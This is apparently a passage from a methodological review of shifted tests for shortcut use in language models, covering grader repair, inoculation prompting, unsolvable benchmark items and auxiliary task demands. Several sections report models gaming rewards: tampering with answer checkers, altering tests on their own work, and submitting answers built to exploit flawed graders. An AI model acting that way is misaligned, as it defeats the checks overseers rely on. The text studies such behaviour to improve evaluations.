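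Once its training is over, a model cannot discover the rule from a single test item, but it could from several solved items in one prompt or from further training on items of this kind. The experimenter could also introduce the problem by training many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best on the shifted test. The remedy is to draw each wrong digit uniformly at random from the four wrong options. A model that knew the digit is never right could still raise its score from 20% to 25% by guessing among the other four. A fully random digit carries no information about the answer, so randomised items are safer for choosing between versions of a model.

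*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), an older image benchmark, uses a fixed reversal. It contains generated pictures of four dog breeds on six kinds of background. In the hard version of its simpler task, most bulldogs in training were in the jungle, most dachshunds in the mountains, most labradors in the snow and most corgis in the desert. In the test, every breed appeared on a background that had been paired with another breed in training, so all bulldogs were in the mountains and all dachshunds in the snow.

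A network that classified images only by their backgrounds would get all of these test images wrong. An ordinary network scored 98–99% on images like the training ones and 71.3% on the test. If the new combinations caused no other difficulty, this score suggests that the network followed the background on a little over a quarter of the test images and recognised the dog on the rest. Consistent with this explanation, the most common error in the hard version was mistaking a dachshund for a labrador, the breed that had been in the snow during training.

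But in the test images "mountains" always appeared with "bulldog", so tuning a network on those images could have rewarded it for learning the new pairing. Lynch and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on data with the training pairings. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each training method by its accuracy on their randomised test. This could not reward a new pairing, because the test had none, but it probably made the reported improvements look somewhat larger than they would be on fresh data.

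Crossed pairings need checking item by item. In the medium version of the simpler *Spawrious* task, the test corgis are in snow, which appears in none of that version's training images. The background is therefore unfamiliar rather than misleading, and the experimenter cannot predict what a network that follows backgrounds would answer. In a more complex task, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other two breeds for the test. A network that follows the background will always be wrong, but each background went with two breeds in training, so the experimenter cannot predict which of the two the network will name.

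### Repairing the grader

If the flaw is in the grader, the experimenter can leave the problems unchanged and mark the answers with a corrected grader, which avoids the side effects of editing a cue. When a model gives its whole answer in one go, the experimenter can mark the same answers with both graders. Neither the difficulty of the problems nor chance variation in the model's answers can then explain a difference between the two scores.

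However, correcting the grader changes only the mark, whereas a wrong digit in the input changes what the copier answers. The model gets no sign that the loophole is closed, so it will keep giving the kind of answer that earned reward in training. A failing mark shows that the answer did not deserve its earlier reward, but not whether the model could have solved the problem, or even whether it did.

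Wang and colleagues also trained models with a mathematics grader that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. They report that the models learned to put a minus sign in front of the final answer but left the reasoning intact. If the bakery problem had no options and the model had to give the number of rolls, a model trained with this grader might list the quantities, write the equation, work out 55 and submit −55. Another might submit −1 without doing any work. Both would get full reward from the flawed grader and none from the corrected one, although the first model carried out nearly all of the approved method. To tell them apart, the experimenter could mark the answers a third time, ignoring the minus sign.

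The reasoning in these experiments looked normal, but it is unclear how often it was also sound. In one printed example, the model got 115,200 instead of 48 on the bookshelf problem and submitted -115,200. The researchers also interrupted a larger model at various points in its reasoning and made it answer at once. It gave negative numbers throughout, so it did not need to finish its reasoning to settle on a negative answer. Without comparing the numbers themselves, one cannot tell whether their absolute values depended on the reasoning.

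The opposite mistake is to treat every failure under the corrected grader as misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues classify a response as shortcut reasoning if it passes the flawed grader and fails the corrected one. In the bakery problem, a model that subtracts in the wrong order will calculate 29 − 84 = −55. This answer meets that definition, although the model didn't try to exploit the flaw.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that a program that passes the tests a model has seen but fails hidden ones may have failed because of a bug. They therefore had a language model judge whether each such program was written to exploit the visible tests. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

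In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) sort programs into three groups: correct, exploiting a loophole, and other, which includes programs that do not run, take too long or give wrong answers. In one setting, they count a working program as exploiting the loophole if the model also supplied a check that is too weak, because the model tried to get round the grader even though it didn't need to. A corrected grader would miss this kind of exploitation.

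Testing the same problems with the loophole open and closed is useful, as Wu and Tang (2026) did in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained small language models on programming problems in a setting where the models could alter the checks on their own work. With the loophole open, one model, Phi-4-mini, exploited it on 99.9% of test problems. With the loophole closed, it solved 1.2% of them, while a copy trained without the loophole solved 15.2%.

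The model could still program despite the 1.2% result. With the loophole closed, it solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, compared with 68.2% for the other copy. It may have lost some ability, but it may also have stopped seriously attempting problems like those in its training.

Researchers need the score with the loophole open to confirm that the model has come to depend on it. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini on easier problems, it kept solving them and never came to depend on the loophole. In that case, a good score from a corrected grader would not have shown how the model behaves after learning to exploit a loophole.

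### When misbehaviour depends on the prompt

Some loopholes come with a cue in the prompt, and removing the cue can stop the misbehaviour without making the model follow the approved method. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It also has access to the code that checks its answer, so it can earn reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering. The researchers separately check the arithmetic against the original puzzle and keep this reliable check out of the training reward, so they can measure both tampering and real solving exactly.

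Khalifa and colleagues first trained several models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved tampering. After reinforcement learning, one of the models tampered on 96% of puzzles. The researchers then tried several remedies, including *inoculation prompting*, a technique from *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The training prompt openly describes or requests the unwanted behaviour, and the experimenter removes that part of the prompt after training. The model is meant to associate the behaviour with the request and behave normally without it.

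In *Countdown-Code*, the extra text told the model that the checker had a loophole and how to use it. The two models tested this way tampered on nearly 100% of puzzles with the text in the prompt and hardly ever without it. An experimenter who tested them only without the text could therefore wrongly conclude that they had learned to solve the puzzles honestly, even though they would tamper almost every time if the text were restored. The researchers describe the behaviour as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized".

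Dropping the text is a removal test, and it has the same weakness as deleting the reference number, because a model that uses the shortcut only when the cue is present will pass. The two cases differ in that the text in *Countdown-Code* also invited the model to use the loophole, so some of the tampering may have been obedience. A prompt that mentioned the loophole without recommending it would be a better test of what the model does when told about the flaw.

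A model can also stop tampering without solving anything. During reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues added instructions that forbade tampering. Tampering fell below 20%, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder wording. When they instead removed the tampering examples before any training, the model hardly ever tampered and solved about 78% of puzzles. Comparing only the tampering rates would have missed most of the difference between these remedies.

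Other work on inoculation prompting suggests that the suppressed behaviour can return without the original prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training also best suppressed it afterwards, once they had removed the prompt. This fits the idea that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the technique on models that they trained to write insecure code, which can lead to misbehaviour well beyond programming. They found, however, that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring the wider misbehaviour back.

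*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar leak with an invented word meant to confine bad behaviour to one context. Replacing the word with English synonyms, or negating the prompt that contained it, often still produced the behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that the leak depends on the state a prompt produces inside the model. Prompts that led to internal states closer to those of the training context brought back more of the behaviour, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. The finding is a correlation from only two behaviours in models from one family.

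None of these three studies tested the models from *Countdown-Code*, so they do not show that tampering would return in those models under other prompts. Still, given their findings, a single clean result without the extra text is weak evidence. A more convincing test would use several prompts, including some that mention the loophole in different words, and report the share of puzzles solved under each.

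The table below lists each operation with what it isolates and the side effect most likely to distort the result.

| Operation | What it isolates | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Whether the model can do the task without the cue | The gap may look strange and cause errors |
| Mask the cue | The same ability, with the layout preserved | The mask is a new object and may influence the answer |
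| Randomise the cue | Whether the answer depends on the cue when the cue carries no information | Some cues are still right by chance |
| Make the cue always wrong | Which route the model takes when the cue and the approved method disagree | A regular pattern of wrong cues can become a new cue |
| Repair the grader | Whether answers that earned reward really solve the task | Sound work with an altered final answer fails, and honest errors can look like exploitation |
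| Drop prompt text about a loophole | Whether the misbehaviour occurs without that text | The misbehaviour may return under another prompt |

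## Keeping the shifted task solvable by the approved method

An edit that disables the shortcut can also make the task impossible, as happened when the faulty script changed the bakery's quantities along with the reference number. The approved method can succeed on a shifted item only if the item has exactly one correct answer, its text contains all the information the method needs, the steps fit within the length limit and use only the tools the experimenter allows, and the grader accepts the method's answer.

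Any of these is easy to violate in the bakery problem. If the experimenter rewrites the options carelessly, 55 might appear twice. A mask meant for the reference number might also hide the 6 in "6 trays". A limit of ten words per response would leave no room for the list and the equation. If the experimenter shuffles the options but forgets to update the answer key, a model that chooses 55 gets no credit.

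Tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, often have similar faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. Impossible items do not always lower scores. One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, includes requests the agent should refuse, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. A program that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

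### Five constraints on a fair task

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* investigates why image classifiers often rely on a photograph's background even when the animal's shape is enough to identify it. Many existing explanations depend on something in the task that pushes the classifier towards a cue such as the background. To exclude these explanations, the researchers studied only tasks that meet five constraints. For each constraint, they also built a small task that violates it and makes a simple classifier fail. This classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest training items on either side. The researchers distinguish the cue from the stable features, which determine the label in every setting. In the word problems, the stable features are the story and the options.

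The most important constraint is that the stable features determine the label completely. If they were noisy, the cue would add information that the learner could not get elsewhere, and even the best classifier for the training data would use it. In the running example, every story must therefore lead to a single answer. If some stories stated only that the bakery sold "a few dozen" rolls, a model would need the digit to get full marks on them. Its reliance on the digit could then be due to the vague stories rather than to how it was rewarded.

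The stable features must also have the same distribution in training and in the test. In the example that violates this, an item is positive if its stable feature is above −0.5. The training values are 2 and 3 for positive items and −2 and −3 for negative ones, so the classifier puts its boundary at 0. In the test, positive items have the value −0.4 and negative ones −0.6, so the classifier gets every positive item wrong even though the cue played no part. Something similar could happen if every training story called for multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third. A model that learned only this recipe would fail on a story in which the bakery buys 29 more rolls. The test can rule out this explanation by keeping the stories and changing only the digit.

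Among items with the same label, the cue must be unrelated to the stable features. This rules out the explanation that the learner relied on a coincidental relation between the cue and the content. For example, if the cue and the stable feature always add up to 1 for positive items and −1 for negative ones, the sum separates the classes so well that the classifier uses it, although the stable feature would be enough. The training set of word problems meets the requirement because all items with the same correct option have the same last digit. The shifted set might violate it. In the bakery problem, a model gets 84 if it forgets to subtract and 113 if it adds instead, and both numbers are among the wrong options. If the experimenter always chose a digit that pointed to an option of this kind, the digit would depend on the story, and a model that made one of these mistakes would look like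 one that copied the cue. Drawing the wrong digit at random removes this dependence.

In training, the cue is limited to two values, such as a yellow or a green background. This rules out failures caused by many weak cues acting together. If many background features each agree with the label slightly more often than not, their sum can separate the whole training set, and the classifier will give it some weight. The word problems need five values, one for each option, but they too should have a single simple cue, so the other three digits of the reference number should be random. If those digits were loosely related to the answer, a model could keep using them after the last digit had changed. The limit on values applies only to training, so a test may also include values that the model has never seen.

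The last constraint is that the learner receives the stable features and the cue separately. In the example that violates it, the stable feature is −1 or +1 and the cue is −0.5 or +0.5, but the learner receives only the stable feature and the sum of the two. Both inputs have the right sign on every training item, so the classifier uses both, even if the cue has nothing to do with the label. It then gives the wrong answer on a positive item if the cue falls below −3. The researchers found a comparable effect in photographs. When they added a line to one colour channel of every image, whatever its label, and made the line brighter in the test, a neural network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. The reference number satisfies the constraint because it is on its own line. A cue hidden in the number of trays would violate it, because the model needs that number to solve the problem and changing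 it changes the answer.

A classifier may rely on the cue even when a task meets all five constraints. In a task with handwritten digits and an artificial background colour, researchers reversed the colours for the test and found that accuracy was lower when colour had been more strongly linked to the label in training. They identify two causes. First, a classifier can use smaller weights if it relies on the cue for most items and on the stable features for the few exceptions. Second, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, picks up the correlation in its first steps and can take extremely long to lose it. Because the task does not require the cue, such a failure provides evidence about training.

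These constraints are enough for a classifier that outputs only a label. A language model also has to write out its solution, so the length limit and the grader matter too.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A widely discussed study shows how unsolvable puzzles can distort a conclusion about reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four kinds of puzzle and made each harder by adding pieces. Accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size, and they concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. Their argument resembles the reasoning behind a shifted test, although they planted no shortcut. It assumes that a model with the right method would also solve the larger puzzles, which is false if those puzzles have no solution.

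In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for more, but *River Crossing Problems* (2018) shows that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (2022) explains why for a closely related puzzle. When there are many people on both banks, the only legal trip carries one person of each kind, so each return trip undoes the trip before it.

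The researchers still scored these puzzles as failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a model would get no credit even for recognising that the puzzle was impossible. The comment began as a joke and was written largely by the model Claude Opus, but Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, accept that some of the flaws it describes are real.

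Lawsen also criticised the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, and the models were limited to 64,000 tokens. A complete list of moves would therefore fit for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though there were only a few trials.

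These flaws do not explain all the failures. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They reply that performance on River Crossing had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. msukhareva makes the same point in a blog post, *On Illusion of Thinking*. On the Tower of Hanoi, models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves is far below the limit. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short because they expect them to be too long, but the evidence is one output posted on social media. This explanation also fits poorly with where the mistakes occurred, since eight disks take 255 moves and the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

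Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat, so the early collapse was not common to all models of the time. It did worst on five pairs with three seats, but reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. The four-seat version is easy despite its size, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair return. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed at around eight disks when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

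Later studies found similar declines on tasks that are solvable but tedious. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often certain words appear in a paragraph and gave them five attempts at each item. GPT-4o got every item right at least once when it had one word to count, but only 30% of items when it had six words to count in longer paragraphs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size.

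Utsho and colleagues take such sudden drops as a sign that models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But a model that followed the right method and made occasional mistakes would show a sudden drop too. If it had an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, it would complete the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks but only 8% with eight. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that the decline on a version of this puzzle fits an accumulation of small random errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into small steps and completes more than a million of them without a mistake. msukhareva objects to the assumption of independence, arguing that later moves should become easier once a model has found the pattern. The cause of the decline is still disputed, but a solvable item can clearly be too long for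 a model that uses the approved method.

### Checking the items

A short program could have detected the impossible River Crossing puzzles. By Utsho and colleagues' formula, six pairs and a boat have only 2¹³, or 8,192, possible arrangements, and a computer can search them all in moments. For some puzzles, a formula can replace the search. Two jugs can measure a whole number of litres only if it is no larger than the bigger jug and is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of their capacities, so jugs of 4 and 6 litres cannot measure 5.

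For the word problems, the experimenter can write the approved method as a program and run it on every shifted item. The program works out the equation from the stored quantities, checks that exactly one option shows the result and submits that option to the same grader used for the models. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use online services under time and rate limits, includes a reference solution for each of its 33 tasks. Its developers ran each solution with 10 random settings, under the same simulated clock as the agents, and all 330 runs passed. A reference solution should always run under the same limits as the models. A program with no output limit would not have revealed that the list of Tower of Hanoi moves for 13 disks was too long for the models to output.

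When a task is so complex that even a good reference program occasionally fails, the program's score is a useful baseline. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations and includes a level of difficulty only if a reference solver succeeds on it. The solver succeeded on 13 of 14 eight-stage investigations, and a strong recent model succeeded on 8. At least five of the model's six failures were therefore on solvable investigations.

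A program that reads stored quantities will not detect a sentence missing from the story, so someone should also solve a random sample of items by hand, using only the text given to the model. If 5% of the items are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd results in a pilot run. If models consistently fail on easy items, those items may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be an unintended shortcut. Popular benchmarks need this inspection too. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that an earlier review found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench.

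The experimenter can also run programs that should fail. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task in which the solver recovers a hidden formula one term at a time. Each new term depends on both the terms found so far and a new batch of data. A program with access to both kept finding the next term, while programs with only one, or with parts of each, did far worse as the formula grew longer. On word problems with a wrong digit in every reference number, a program that copies the digit and one that returns an empty response should both score zero.

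The experimenter should record the number of operations, the length of the worked solution and how many responses reach the length limit for both the original and the shifted items. They should count responses that the limit cuts off separately from wrong answers. A task that is short enough for one model may be too long for another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of a simple task in a single response, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out only 120.

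### When following the cue is reasonable

The experimenter can run these checks only after deciding what the approved method may use. Part of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was about this decision. For Lawsen, a program that prints the moves counted as a solution. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and they liken solving the puzzles with tools to using software in an exam on integration by hand. Both tests are legitimate, but they have different approved methods and can give very different results. In the experiments by Koplow and colleagues, accuracy collapsed on long formulas when models worked unaided, but not when they could write and run code.

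The same question arises about cues that look like advice, unlike the last digit of a reference number. Suppose the bakery problem instead comes with the line "Teacher's note: the answer is option 2". A model that calculates 55 has to choose between its own answer and the teacher's. Suppose also that the model solves 94% of such problems correctly, teachers' notes are right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 0.94 × 0.01, or 0.94%, of cases, and only the note is right in 0.06 × 0.99, or 5.94%. When just one of them is right, it is the note 86% of the time.

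A model that reasoned this way would follow the note whenever the two disagreed. If every note in the shifted test were wrong, it would score about 0%, the same as a model that never read the stories.

Whether a model that follows the note has taken a shortcut depends on the approved method. If the method lets the model defer to a teacher, the method leads to option 2 on this item. The first requirement for a shifted test then fails, and the item can't distinguish the approved method from the shortcut. If the method is to answer from the story alone, the item is fair, and a model that follows the note has departed from the method, even if its reasons are sensible. The method could also let the model use the note as a check, recalculating whenever the note disagrees with its answer and keeping that answer if it gets the same result again. This version still leads to option 4.

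The test is fair even when using the forbidden cue is a sensible bet, because it measures whether the model follows the approved method. Any cue that was always right in training, including the digit, has arguably earned some trust, which is a good reason not to call a model irrational or dishonest for using it. The instructions matter more for judging the model's conduct. Wang and colleagues had told their models not to cheat, so copying a hint went against an explicit request. Without such an instruction, copying shows that the model relied on the hint, but not that it disobeyed a request.

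Before seeing any results, the experimenter should write down whether the approved method may use the cue. Otherwise, they could count reliance on the teacher as legitimate in a reasoning-rewarded model but as a shortcut in a result-rewarded one.

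## Extra difficulty that hurts both routes

A shifted item can have exactly one correct answer, which a reference program finds without trouble, and still defeat a model that follows the approved method. The usual reason is an *auxiliary demand*, a skill that the item requires but that the experiment does not aim to measure. Suppose the experimenter worries that models remember old word problems, and therefore rewrites the shifted ones in base 9, a notation that has only the digits 0 to 8 and in which "10" means nine. The bakery problem becomes:

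> Ref. 7302. All quantities are in base 9. A bakery bakes 6 trays of 15 rolls and sells 32 rolls. How many rolls are left?
> (1) 54 (2) 103 (3) 135 (4) 61 (5) 72

The quantities are the same as before, but in base nine the 14 rolls per tray become 15, the 29 rolls sold become 32, and the answer, 55, becomes 61. Option 4 is still correct and the reference number still points to option 2. But a model could list the quantities, write the right equation and then calculate as if the numbers were in base ten. It would get 6 × 15 − 32 = 58, which is not among the options. If it did this on every item and then guessed, its score would fall from 94% to about 20%, although it had never used the digit. With random digits instead of wrong ones, the copier would also score about 20%, and the test would not distinguish the two models.

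Wrong digits would separate them, but they help less with a model that solves the problems it can and copies the digit when it gets stuck. This model would look for 58, fail to find it and choose option 2. It would have solved the same problem written in ordinary numbers, so the experimenter would overestimate how often it takes the shortcut.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish auxiliary demands from the difficulty of the task itself. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the task harder, whereas putting the sums into a story adds an auxiliary demand. The distinction depends on what the test is meant to measure. In the running example, the experimenter wants to measure reading the story, because the approved method begins by listing the quantities in it, but does not want to measure calculating in base 9.

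Hu and Frank also found that the same demand does not affect all models equally. They compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same knowledge. To test grammar, for example, they either asked a model which of two sentences was better or checked which one it gave the higher probability. The more demanding versions produced lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Giving two models identical items therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. A result-rewarded model that copied digits throughout its training may have had less practice at arithmetic. If base 9 lowered its score by 30 points and the reasoning-rewarded model's by only 10, the experimenter could mistake the 20-point difference for an effect of the shortcut.

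### The letter-string dispute

Researchers can disagree about whether a skill is auxiliary, as they did in a dispute over analogies. The models tested, GPT-4 and its predecessors, are far weaker than current ones, so the experiments matter here mainly for their design. The experiments contained no planted shortcut, but some researchers suspected that the models relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet, and puzzles based on it, many times in training.

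In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and makes the same change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then tried alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters reordered, and two "alphabets" made of symbols. Each problem included its alphabet, so solvers didn't have to remember the new order.

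Over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% of the problems right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the GPT models did worse on the shuffled ones and worse still on the symbols. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could use the new alphabets. When they asked GPT-4 for the letter before or after a given one, it answered at least 93% correctly with every kind of alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

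Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffling the alphabet adds a counting task. Their fully shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. To see why b f z t becomes b f z n, the solver has to notice that n comes one place after t. In other problems, the letter jumped two places. They argued that this requires converting letters into positions in the list, which GPT-4 did badly. It was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were, with distances from −2 to 2.

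They then let GPT-4 write and run code, and it used code to look up the positions without being told to. Its accuracy became statistically indistinguishable from people's (P = 0.92, meaning that chance alone would usually produce a gap at least as large). Because this set-up differed from plain GPT-4 in other ways, such as any hidden prompts that came with it, they also ran it with an instruction not to use code. It then scored 22.5%, against 21.7% for plain GPT-4, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing without code helped a little, but left it well behind people.

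This is a good design for finding an auxiliary demand, because the researchers measured the suspected weakness directly, supplied the missing skill, and checked that nothing else in the set-up explained the gain. The preprint of the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), reports that performance was nearly identical on a newly shuffled alphabet, so the model had not simply memorised published problems. It also reports that GPT-4 failed nine of ten problems that extended a sequence by a jump of two places. In those nine, it did not use code to measure the jump and wrongly assumed a jump of one.

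### Is counting part of the task?

Lewis and Mitchell answered the preprint in a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They argue that the solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, and that the shuffled problems are meant to test this understanding. They add that Hofstadter, who proposed letter-string analogies, wanted to study general analogy-making and deliberately kept arithmetic out.

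The reply works best for jumps of one place, where a solver can find t in the list and read off the next letter. GPT-4 was very good at this in their check. But a solver must first work out how t and n are related to know what rule to apply, and that is harder than naming the letter after t. The 10.8% result suggests that GPT-4 failed at this step, although that result comes from a different version of GPT-4 and a more thoroughly shuffled alphabet.

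Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, lean towards Webb and colleagues, noting that people also have to keep track of how many times to apply "next" but can easily look back at the printed alphabet, so the same demand may affect their performance little. On their account, a demand is genuine if it lowers performance and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. The code experiment is good evidence that the demand is genuine. Whether it is auxiliary depends on whether recognising "next" in an unfamiliar list is part of analogical reasoning, which test scores cannot settle. This question is easier for an experimenter with a planted shortcut, because the approved method already defines which skills are under test.

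Lewis and Mitchell also object that code turns the puzzle into a familiar one. If letters are numbered from 1 by their position in the puzzle's alphabet, b f z t → b f z n becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and the target p d i c becomes 21 22 23 24. The next number is obviously 25, which the code translates back into s. Such number sequences are probably at least as common in training data as the alphabet. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar version and wrote the translation itself.

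That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4 with code can solve unfamiliar analogies. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that GPT-4 reasons well only about familiar sequences, because a model with that limitation could also succeed by translating letters into numbers. A better test would supply the missing skill without numbers, for instance by stating in words which letter follows each letter in the problem. If GPT-4 then did as well as people, the obstacle would have been looking up letters in the list.

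The gain from code was also uneven, as Lewis and Mitchell note. The error counts in the preprint by Webb and colleagues imply that GPT-4 with code solved 64 of 80 problems of four types, but only 6 of 20 that required sorting letters and none of the 20 that required repairing a faulty sequence. Of the 34 wrong answers on sorting and repairing, 22 followed some valid alternative rule, but the scoring accepted only one answer per problem. In one sorting example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters".

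Other results suggest that counting isn't the whole explanation. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one entry missing. Moving the gap from the bottom-right corner to a random place lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people did slightly better. The task involves no counting along an alphabet, and in a simple check GPT-4 located the gap nine times out of nine. But a different auxiliary demand could be responsible. When the gap is in the middle, the model has to use the text that comes after it as well, instead of only continuing the text.

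*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) searched another model, Llama-3.1 70B, for a representation of "next" that it used across tasks, and did not find one. The researchers acknowledge that differences between their tasks might explain this. The model's accuracy on letter strings fell further the more the alphabet differed from the ordinary one. Both sides would expect that, because each displaced letter makes memorised order less useful and means the model must consult the list more often.

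Lewis and Mitchell's original result therefore did not show that GPT-4 was unable to reason by analogy. The code experiment shows that much of the failure came from handling the list, but it does not show how much GPT-4 still depended on familiar material.

### What a comprehension check can rule out

Lewis and Mitchell's check, which asked for neighbouring letters, comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024). They tested four language models on 11 tasks under ordinary and altered conditions, such as adding in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100. A model might fail only because it overlooked the instruction and added in base 10. To detect this, they used a *counterfactual comprehension check*, a much simpler task under the same altered conditions, whose answer differs from the ordinary one.

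For base 9, the check is to name the next whole number. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 but 29 in base 10, so the answer shows which base the model is using. The number after 24 is 25 in both bases, but items like this are still useful because they catch a model that has merely learned to carry every time. The check should use the same wording about base 9 as the main task, since its purpose is to find out whether that wording works.

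A model that passes has probably understood the instruction, so its errors on the main task are less likely to come from ignoring the new notation. Passing doesn't show that the model can do everything the main task requires. Going from 28 to 30 takes a single carry, but the bakery problem also requires multiplying 6 by 15 in base 9, which depends on getting 33 for 6 × 5. The model might also use base 9 correctly in a one-line question but switch back to base 10 halfway through a longer solution.

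A failed check is harder to interpret, because the check is itself a task. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs in which list positions start from 1 instead of 0. Their check still required the model to work out the output of a short program, so a model that understood the new numbering could fail by making an ordinary programming mistake. Giving the same check under ordinary conditions helps to distinguish such a mistake from a failure to understand the numbering.

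GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the altered conditions. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to procedures that the models had learned only for the ordinary version. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 9 is hardly more difficult than base 8, so familiarity is the likelier explanation. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but left a substantial one in bases 9, 11 and 16.

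This dependence on familiarity is a problem in a planted-shortcut experiment because a model that faithfully follows the approved method will also make more mistakes in a notation it has seldom used, and we can't tell from those mistakes whether it would copy a digit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that they could not always keep the altered task as hard as the original. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Finding a note of a well-known melody in a new key takes two steps if one first recalls the note in the usual key and then transposes it.

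### Testing the skills separately

A comprehension check covers one simple skill, while a shifted item may require several. In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend testing the relevant subtasks separately. For the base-9 word problems, the experimenter could use one set of items that gives the calculation 6 × 15 − 32 without a story, and a second that gives the story in ordinary numbers without a reference number. A third set could state the result and ask only which option shows it.

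Suppose a model gets 40% of the bare calculations right. If it follows the approved method on the word problems and guesses whenever its calculation goes wrong, it should score about 52%, which is the 40% plus a fifth of the remaining 60%. A score of 50% would then not be evidence of the shortcut, even though it is 44 points below the original test score. The 52% is optimistic, because a model may calculate less reliably within a word problem than on a bare calculation.

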